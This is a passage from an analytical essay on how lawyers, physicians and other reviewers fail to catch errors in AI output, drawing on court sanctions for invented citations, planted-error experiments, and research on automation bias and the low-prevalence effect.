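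Local lawyers have failed in the same role elsewhere. A Delaware court discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief, and the judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge fined two of them but not the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes an Alberta case in which a lawyer filed an outside contractor's brief that contained invented citations. The appeal court held the lawyer ultimately responsible.

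### Failures after a warning

Reviewers can keep failing even after someone tells them about the problem. Two of the lawyers above carried on after a specific warning about their own filings.

Shahid's appeal papers named the two invented cases and argued that they made the order void. Lynch's brief in reply did not address the point. Eleven of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, and Lynch used one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay her client's legal fees. The appeals court imposed a penalty of $2,500, the most it could. Of the four ways a review can fail, this comes closest to seeing an error and not acting on it, although Lynch may never have read the argument properly.

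Wilson's case is better documented. She apologised in person to Aycock, a federal judge, on 20 January 2026 and promised to change her practice. On 16 and 18 March she submitted two filings to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. She admitted to that court, too, that she had not verified AI-generated documents. When she submitted those filings, Aycock had not yet penalised her for the same mistake. In June, Aycock fined her $2,500 and barred her from the court for two years.

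Ridgeway, by contrast, responded to the same hearing order by having someone analyse every citation in Withers's filings since the case had arrived in Mississippi, and she gave the court a chart of the results. The analysis found further misstatements of law, a fake quotation, and one of the invented cases in another filing. An ordinary check could easily find these errors, and Ridgeway's side had missed them earlier because nobody had done one.

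These individual reactions don't show how most lawyers respond to a warning. Someone who stops using AI carelessly after a first reprimand does not appear in a second case. But Wilson shows that someone can still skip a one-minute check despite a warning, a public apology and the prospect of sanctions.

### A consultancy report for the Australian government

Documents outside the courts can pass several reviewers in the same way. In 2025 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that helps enforce welfare rules. The report, which cost about 440,000 Australian dollars, cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

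Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and repaid part of its fee.

Deloitte and the department could both have checked the references before publication. It is unclear whether anyone at either did. Rudge had no adversarial reason to check the report and no duty to review it, but he happened to know the field and one of the supposed authors. A reader without that knowledge would have had little reason to suspect the book.

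### Who failed and who found the errors

| Document | Who let the errors through | What is known about how | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | The drafter and the firm's citation review | The drafter ignored the checking policy; unclear for the second review | Opposing lawyers |
| Order in *Shahid* | The husband's lawyer and the trial judge | Unclear for both; the lawyer later ignored a warning | The wife's side, on appeal |
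| Order in *Payne* | The prosecutor and the trial judge | The prosecutor did not check; unclear for the judge | The Georgia Supreme Court |
| Filings in *Withers* | All four lawyers | None checked the citations they had signed | The trial judge |
| Deloitte's report | Deloitte and the department | Unclear for both | An outside academic |

In all five cases, someone outside the group that had written or approved the document found the errors. Errors that colleagues catch in a draft leave no public record, so these cases can't show that outsiders are better reviewers than insiders.

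The most commonly admitted failure is not checking at all. None of these cases clearly shows a reviewer who looked up an invented citation and was still fooled. Admissions may give a skewed picture, however, because a lawyer can easily say that she failed to verify a citation, while a judge who signed a faulty order seldom has to explain what he did.

The cases show why adding reviewers may help less than it seems. Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, would miss 10% of fake citations. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the fakes get past both. If the second reviewer signs whatever the first has approved, 10% do. Ridgeway and McClinton were second reviewers of this kind. The Georgia judges may have been too, if they assumed that a lawyer would not put invented cases in a draft order.

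Case reports can't show how often a second reviewer simply relies on the first. McClinton's habit came to light only because Williams's filings contained invented cases and a judge tried to look them up. Other local lawyers may lend their signatures in the same way, but courts have no reason to ask about it if the citations are real or nobody looks them up.

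## Experiments: experts reviewing AI drafts that contain planted errors

Court records can't show what share of incorrect AI output lawyers catch, because nobody knows how many faulty drafts they corrected before filing. Experimenters can measure this catch rate by giving reviewers drafts with planted errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, treats it as the most critical rate in AI-assisted legal work, but nobody seems to have published a planted-error test with lawyers. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, with a little from teachers and programmers.

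### How a planted-error experiment works

Experimenters insert errors into some drafts and ask professionals to review all of them, without saying which are faulty. If 20 reviewers each see four faulty drafts, they have 80 chances to catch an error, and the catch rate is the number they catch divided by 80. This rate doesn't depend on whether an opponent would have noticed the mistake later or a court would have reported it.

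A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of sound drafts that reviewers wrongly question, because a reviewer who rejects every draft catches every error.

It also helps to know how the reviewers would have done without AI, because they might have made the same errors on their own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists made diagnoses both with and without an AI system. The system's errors were not planted. It displayed a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final answer matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the system could have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in only 12.

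### Twenty physicians and eighteen patient messages

Biro and colleagues tested how physicians review AI drafts in an April 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained an error.

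Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One reply misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, epocrates reports. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty replies. Only five physicians flagged the reply about the child, and only one corrected all four errors.

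Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty reply unedited. They may have barely read it. But 65% to 75% left the error in, so at least a fifth must have edited the reply and still missed the error. Court records rarely document this kind of failure.

Two of the errors, a misspelled medicine and outdated vaccine advice, were a bit like invented citations because a quick lookup would have exposed them. The other two were omissions of a warning that the patient needed urgent care. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's physicians caught the omissions about as often as the factual errors. *From Process to Evidence* argues that reviewers can find an omission only by redoing the work, since nothing in the text points to what is absent, which would suggest a lower catch rate. One likely reason the rates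 were similar is that the physicians had the patient's message in front of them, so redoing the work meant rereading a short text, whereas a lawyer checking whether a brief omits an important precedent has to search for it.

After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound replies may have made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the number of errors didn't vary. The experiment also had no group that answered the messages without AI, and some physicians might have missed the child's ketoacidosis on their own.

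### Doubting a score and leaving one's own unchanged

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) also measured false alarms. They built an AI system that scores teaching videos and recruited 12 people with teaching experience to check its scores. Each rater first watched 12 videos and scored them from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores or reasons. In a second round, the raters saw both, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores.

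Dong and colleagues warned raters in the instructions that the AI assistant could be wrong and told them to check its scores rather than copy them. The instructions didn't mention that the researchers had changed some of those scores by at least two points. The researchers then discarded the changes that a rater could not have recognised as wrong from the video alone, which left 26 planted errors. With 12 raters, that gave 312 chances to catch an error.

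The raters caught 44% of the planted errors, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. They also rated 10% of the sound scores that low. They were better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%), and large errors than small ones. But they caught only 55% of the errors even when the researchers had changed a score by four points, from one end of the scale to the other.

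A false-alarm rate of 10% becomes a problem when errors are rare. About a quarter of the scores in this analysis were faulty (26 of 106), so around 59% of the raters' doubts were justified. If only 2% had been faulty, the same catch and false-alarm rates would mean that just 8% of the doubts were justified. Reviewers whose suspicions are wrong eleven times out of twelve may well start to ignore them.

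The raters revised their own rating in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of the cases with a sound AI score, which is hardly a difference. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without necessarily changing their own rating. Schwartz made a similar mistake when he failed to find *Varghese* and submitted it anyway.

The resemblance is only partial, though, because the raters had already given a score of their own, and one who distrusted the AI often had good reason to leave that score alone. They could correct the AI's score only by recording disagreement. Only 17% of the revisions in response to planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one, or about 11 of the 312 ratings, so the planted errors misled very few raters. The experiment is better evidence that an employer who looks only at the final rating will miss most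 of the reviewers' doubts.

Whether a score is right is also less clear-cut than whether a cited case exists. One researcher set the reference scores after reading both the raters' and the AI's comments, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the raters' ability to tell planted errors from sound scores was almost the same under four other ways of setting the reference scores.

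Reviewers can also miss real mistakes when they lack the knowledge to judge them. In one of the videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake.

### Physicians who read the cited sources

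*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when reviewers have to look at the sources an AI system cites. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They had to say whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

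The researchers did not plant errors, but they knew the correct answers, so they could identify CORA's own mistakes. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%).

Whether physicians kept the right answer depended heavily on how they judged the citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they found no supporting passage, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that no passage could really have supported that answer, since it was wrong in all of these cases. So in the second set of decisions, the physicians checked the passages for support and misjudged them. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact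 was missing.

This is the best evidence here that reviewers who look at the cited passages can still be fooled, but it rests on only 48 decisions. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. To establish the direction, an experiment would have to randomly pair wrong answers with different kinds of citation.

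CORA also helped far more often than it harmed, correcting 110 wrong answers and spoiling 23 right ones. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain might have come from taking a second look at the question.

### Other comparisons with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the participants, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

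Physicians given sound recommendations made the right diagnosis their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, it got about 62% of those with faulty advice right. Some physicians never looked at the advice, so this figure doesn't measure how often they caught errors. The study also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice.

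*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

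The form of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with GPT-4's advice and some without AI. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, the radiologists' answer matched it about 25% to 31% of the time, and about 30% of the time when GPT-4 also explained its reasoning step by step. When GPT-4 ranked five diagnoses and put a wrong one first, their answer matched that one 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate overall than those without AI.

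However, GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one unusual case could considerably shift the figures for wrong diagnoses. Also, a radiologist whose diagnosis matched GPT-4's may have reached it independently, as most of the lung pathologists apparently did.

AI has a different effect on programmers, influencing where they look when they review code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a review by ChatGPT. When they had ChatGPT's review, they mostly looked at the lines it had commented on and kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. They also saved no time, even when the researchers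 supplied a review that pointed out every planted fault, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

### Reviewers who did well

Some results are better. Gertz and colleagues took 200 radiology reports and inserted common errors, such as omissions, misspellings and confusion of left and right, into 100 of them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%.

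These rates are more than twice as high as in Biro's experiment. The type of error can't fully explain the gap, because at least 13 of Biro's 20 physicians failed to correct a misspelled medicine. A more likely explanation is that Gertz's radiologists were looking for errors, while Biro's physicians were trying to get replies out to patients, as a doctor with a full inbox would be. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including specialty and the kind of document, so comparing them can't show whether the task caused the gap. Experiments that vary the warnings or rewards reviewers get are a better test.

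Pathologists also resisted most wrong advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. Wrong AI advice led the experts to abandon a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images, which didn't make these reversals more common but did make the resulting errors larger.

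This 7% includes only cases in which wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. It leaves out cases in which an expert was wrong both before and after the advice, so it doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors.

The results are hard to line up, because the researchers measured different things:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Faulty outputs | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
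| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 replies, planted | Caught about 33% | None |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 raters with teaching experience | 26 scores, planted | Caught 44%, with 10% false alarms | Raters' own earlier scores |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | The AI's own errors | Kept a right answer against wrong advice in 65% of decisions | Physicians' own earlier answers |
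| Trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, planted | 76.1% right across all six cases, against 90.5% | Group with sound advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions, planted | 20% to 46% right, against 80% to 82% | Same readers with correct suggestions |
| Gertz and colleagues | Radiologists | 100 of 200 reports, planted | Caught 80% to 89% | GPT-4 on the same reports, which caught 83% |

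### How realistic the error rates are

A common objection to these experiments is that the AI is wrong far too often. In Biro's experiment, 22% of the replies were faulty. In Dratsch's, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, the AI was wrong in half of one group's cases. By comparison, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47% in 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes.

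But doctors sign whole notes, and if hallucinations occurred independently at that per-sentence rate, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one. Fox and colleagues also report that 31.3% of 565 notes from three AI products already in use contained at least one verified failure. So Biro's 22% is not obviously too high for a whole document, although many real failures are surely less serious than missing a child's ketoacidosis.

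If Biro and colleagues are right that reliable output makes reviewers less vigilant, the experiments may overstate the catch rate for errors that are rarer in practice than in the experiments. They could also understate it, because the reviewers' mistakes had no real consequences. A bad reply in Biro's experiment could not have harmed a patient, and a physician answering a real child's family might read more carefully. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

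Most of the tasks also required more judgement than checking whether a citation exists. Chanda's physicians had to decide whether a passage proved a medical claim, and they were not allowed to consult other sources. Lawyers who look up each citation should catch far more than a third of invented cases, but none of these experiments measures how many lawyers would look them up.

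## Experiments and court experience: do rewards, penalties and warnings make people check?

The argument from invented citations rests on the assumption that lawyers had strong reasons to check because they had so much to lose. Its strength depends on how much incentives affect checking. Researchers have tested small payments, imagined disasters and warnings in experiments, and courts have used fines since 2023.

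### Pay and feedback together

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants worked on seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

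Most participants had a ChatGPT window beside the puzzles, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14.

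These averages include the nearly half of puzzles for which participants never opened the chat. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time. Participants with access to the assistant were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), even though it was wrong about half the time.

The third experiment tested whether incentives would help. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. The same people also learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

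| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after consulting the assistant | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the assistant | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without an assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The paid group rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted 58% of the wrong advice.

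Wrong advice also lowered the paid group's accuracy at least as much as the unpaid group's. The paid group solved 64.2% of puzzles without the assistant but only 45.5% when it was available and wrong, a drop of 19 points, compared with 12 in the unpaid group. Each participant attempted only one puzzle without the assistant, so the difference between those drops may be chance. Still, much of the paid group's improvement seems to have come from working harder at the puzzles in general.

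The experiment can't show how much the money contributed, because participants got either both pay and feedback or neither. Pay gives people a reason to think a puzzle through, while feedback shows them, seconds after they copy a wrong answer, that the assistant makes mistakes. That alone could lead them to distrust it on the next puzzle. Answers to the first puzzle would help separate the two effects, since participants gave them before they had any feedback.

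The distinction matters for the courts because a fine resembles pay, and lawyers get very little feedback. A lawyer who files an invented case may hear about it from the judge or the other side weeks later, or never. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that AI users in general have no reason to question the tool if they never find out the truth. If feedback caused most of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, larger fines alone would not reproduce it.

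### Pay without feedback

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested pay separately in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details on which their AI model's advice was almost always wrong.

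Without pay, people who had no AI advice got 27.5% of the questions right, and people who had it got 9.2%. Access to the AI also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted the AI's wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own.

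In three of the experiments, some participants won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The paper describes no feedback on individual answers. Pay raised accuracy among people with AI advice from 10% to 17% in the first experiment, 11% to 16% in the second and 7% to 14% in the third. Paid participants without AI advice got between 27% and 33% right, about twice the rate of paid participants with it.

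Pay also made people ask for the advice slightly less often. In the second of these experiments, participants could choose whether to see the advice, and a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. On average, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.3 when it wasn't.

In that second experiment, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right and declined to answer 8%, which leaves about 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost roughly six cents per question on average, although they could have avoided any loss by declining every time. Paid participants without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, so they almost broke even. The screen showed the penalty with every question, but people with AI kept incurring it, probably because they didn't realize they were losing money.

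Participants could win up to 60 cents in total, more than the base payment of 30 pence for taking part, which weakens the objection that 10 cents is too little to matter. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that larger sums, or a threat to someone's reputation, might do more. They also cite experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which holding people accountable for accuracy made them less likely to follow an automated aid into an error. A lawyer's situation is closer to that kind of accountability than to a small bonus.

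The task also differs from checking a citation, because a lawyer can settle whether a case exists by looking it up. Nobody can work out the colour of a uniform from the question, so participants who didn't remember the film had to trust the AI, decline to answer or search elsewhere, and the researchers did not record whether anyone searched. Trusting the AI was not foolish, since participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. The closest parallel is a lawyer who looks for a case, finds nothing and can still leave it out. Marcoccia's participants rarely declined to answer, even when doing so would have saved them money.

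### Imagined deaths

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), the stakes were imagined lives rather than money. The study was the simulated drone mission in which a robot's random objections changed most participants' minds. Before the mission, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. Participants then saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. After the robot gave feedback, they chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

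The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

Holbrook told Scientific American that the participants "were really trying". They may well have been, but everyone got the same grave scenario, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been less careful in a trivial game. Participants who had first identified a target as civilian were less willing to change their minds than those who had identified it as an enemy, which suggests that the stakes had some influence.

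Participants also had good reason to switch to the robot's answer. They could not see the symbol again, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Those in the online experiment also rated the robot's ability at the task higher than their own, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that people overestimate an AI system they know little about, but much weaker evidence that people won't check when they can.

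### Warnings

The robot had said when introducing itself that it could make mistakes, but most participants deferred to it anyway. Dong and colleagues' raters had been told in their instructions that the AI could be wrong, yet they missed more than half of the planted errors. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the warning, so the warnings may still have helped somewhat.

A Boston University study described in Scientific American tested more specific warnings. The researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both kinds of task. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify the source summaries, but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics problems, which few did. Scientific American does not give the number of students, and a small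 study could have missed a modest effect on mathematics.

Some of the students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics. If prior trust was the reason, warnings may work best on people who already half believe them. That would be mildly encouraging for citations, since invented cases are now probably the best-known fault of AI systems in law. *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* reports that a Westlaw search in late July 2026 found 475 decisions that mentioned AI hallucinations. But Sullivan & Cromwell had warned its lawyers during training, and its emergency motion still contained invented material.

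Other students blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that time is the main problem. They gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and let others take as long as they liked. The two groups followed wrong advice at nearly the same rate, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it.

The time limit did reduce people's accuracy on the puzzles without the assistant, from 46.9% to 32.6%. Participants who consulted a wrong assistant under time pressure got the right answer only 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% across all three experiments. So a rushed reviewer may reject a bad answer and then have no time to find a good one. A lawyer can delete an invented case quickly but may need hours to find a real one that supports the same point, so a lawyer with a deadline has a reason not to look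 for invented cases.

### Fines and suspensions

Courts can impose far larger penalties than any of these experimenters, but some judges think even those have failed. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana, which wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" and that penalties had to increase.

However, the court was writing early. The Charlotin database has only 18 American entries involving lawyers for 2023 and 2024 combined, so few lawyers can have known a colleague whom a court had fined for citing an invented case. The steep increase in 2025 is more troubling because the risk was much better known by then, though wider use of AI could also explain the increase.

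Repeat offenders provide more direct evidence. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one of his filings cited an invented case and had promised not to do it again. A justice noted that he then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". Scientific American reports that another court sanctioned at least one other lawyer that week for continuing after a warning. These repeat offences, like Kathleen Wilson's return to filing invented cases, show that a personal warning is not always enough, but they don't show how often one works.

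Garner, who writes on legal style and usage, thinks that the incentives have clearly changed. Judges and bar associations urged lawyers for decades to check their citations, but many didn't because checking took time and a bad citation rarely had serious consequences. Courts now fine the lawyer who signed the filing, not the client. The damage to a lawyer's reputation has also grown, because an invented citation suggests that the lawyer let a machine do the thinking, whereas a bad citation used to suggest haste.

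Courts have also become stricter about how lawyers respond when an error is found. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found that a lawyer's repeated denials of AI use were knowing or reckless. It also held that a lawyer can't remedy the original false statement by quietly replacing an invented case with a real one. In *Lichfield v. Kubler* (July 2026), the Tenth Circuit criticised lawyers who corrected their brief only after judges questioned them about it at oral argument. Such rulings give lawyers a reason to admit errors early, but they affect checking before filing only if lawyers expect someone to notice the errors.

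Garner does not claim that lawyers' behaviour has changed. He points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check citations, and that firms have little reason to publicise a change of habit prompted by an embarrassment. He compares the sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers more careful as long as the cameras keep catching people.

### Slow to work, or too weak

Penalties may work but take time. Most lawyers will never receive one, so they have to learn from other people's cases, and there were few of those before 2025. New decisions have levelled off in 2026, while lawyers' use of AI has probably kept growing. If so, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings now ends in a decision about invented material. More careful checking would explain that, but so would better AI models or delays in updating the database.

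On the more pessimistic reading, penalties help a little and then stop helping. Shaw and Nave's paid participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and paid participants in Marcoccia's experiments did about half as well with AI as without it. Larger penalties might have little effect on someone who feels sure the answer is right, because that person sees no risk.

The experiments show that incentives can make a difference. A few cents changed people's behaviour within minutes, on tasks where checking was harder than looking up a case. For the courts, an audit would be more informative than another count of sanctions. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a court began fining lawyers, and compare the change with that in a court that had not.

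It also matters how likely lawyers think they are to be caught. A $5,000 fine is a much weaker incentive for someone who expects nobody to look up the cases than for someone who expects the judge to look up every one. Judge Guido Calabresi of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit told Garner that his clerks check the citations in every brief before he reads the arguments, but few lawyers can expect that in every court. The lawyers who filed invented cases may have seen little reason to check, even if the penalties were severe. That makes their failures weaker evidence about what people do when incentives are strong.

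Garner hopes that lawyers who get used to checking whether a case exists will also start checking whether it supports their point. He also sees how the opposite could happen. As AI tools improve, more of the remaining errors will be real cases that lawyers misquote or stretch, which they often tolerated before AI. These errors take more work to check for, and lawyers are less likely to get caught making them because opponents and judges have to read the case to notice.

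## Theory: when a reviewer checks and when the reviewer stops

Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings may have stopped paying attention, or they may have decided that checking wasn't worth the time. Psychologists and engineers studied failures of attention for decades before language models existed, mostly in people who monitor control panels or read X-rays. Whether checking is worth the time depends on how long it takes, how often errors occur, and how much harm a missed error would do. A short calculation shows what a reviewer who weighed these factors correctly would do.

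### Monitoring a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for failures, which people do badly. She cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A lawyer can likewise come to sign court filings without noticing what is in them.

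Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is working properly. She called the operator's task impossible when the computer makes decisions that are beyond human judgement. Invented cases don't create this problem, because a lawyer can look them up. But an AI that invents cases violates one of her design rules, that automatic systems should fail obviously.

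The half-hour limit applies to people who have to watch continuously, but a lawyer checking a brief can take a break. Research on complacency, which means checking an automated system less closely than one should, fits the lawyer's situation better. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A lawyer who has to finish an argument, call a client and check an AI draft is in that position. If competing work is the main cause, giving the reviewer fewer other tasks should help more than telling them to concentrate.

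### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In the original result, as recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

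Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, so half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In that session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

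The session also differed from normal work in that the six radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. But this knowledge should, if anything, have made them less careful, so rarity remains the most likely explanation. The result gives more reason to suspect that planted-error experiments, which have high error rates, overstate how often reviewers catch rarer errors.

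People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed two reasons why people miss rare targets, which Kunar and colleagues summarise. When targets are rare, people give up the search sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Both could affect a citation check. A lawyer who finds the first five cases in the database may not look up the other fifteen, and one who can't find a case may decide that the database is incomplete, much as Schwartz did with *Varghese*.

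The second mistake, blaming the database for a failed search, can be reasonable. Suppose a database lacks 2% of real cases. If 6.57% of an AI system's citations are fake, about 78% of the citations a lawyer can't find there will be fake. If only 0.1% are fake, that share falls to about 5%, and the lawyer who blames the database is nearly always right. So as AI systems produce fewer fakes, a failed search becomes weaker evidence of one, even though each remaining fake does just as much damage.

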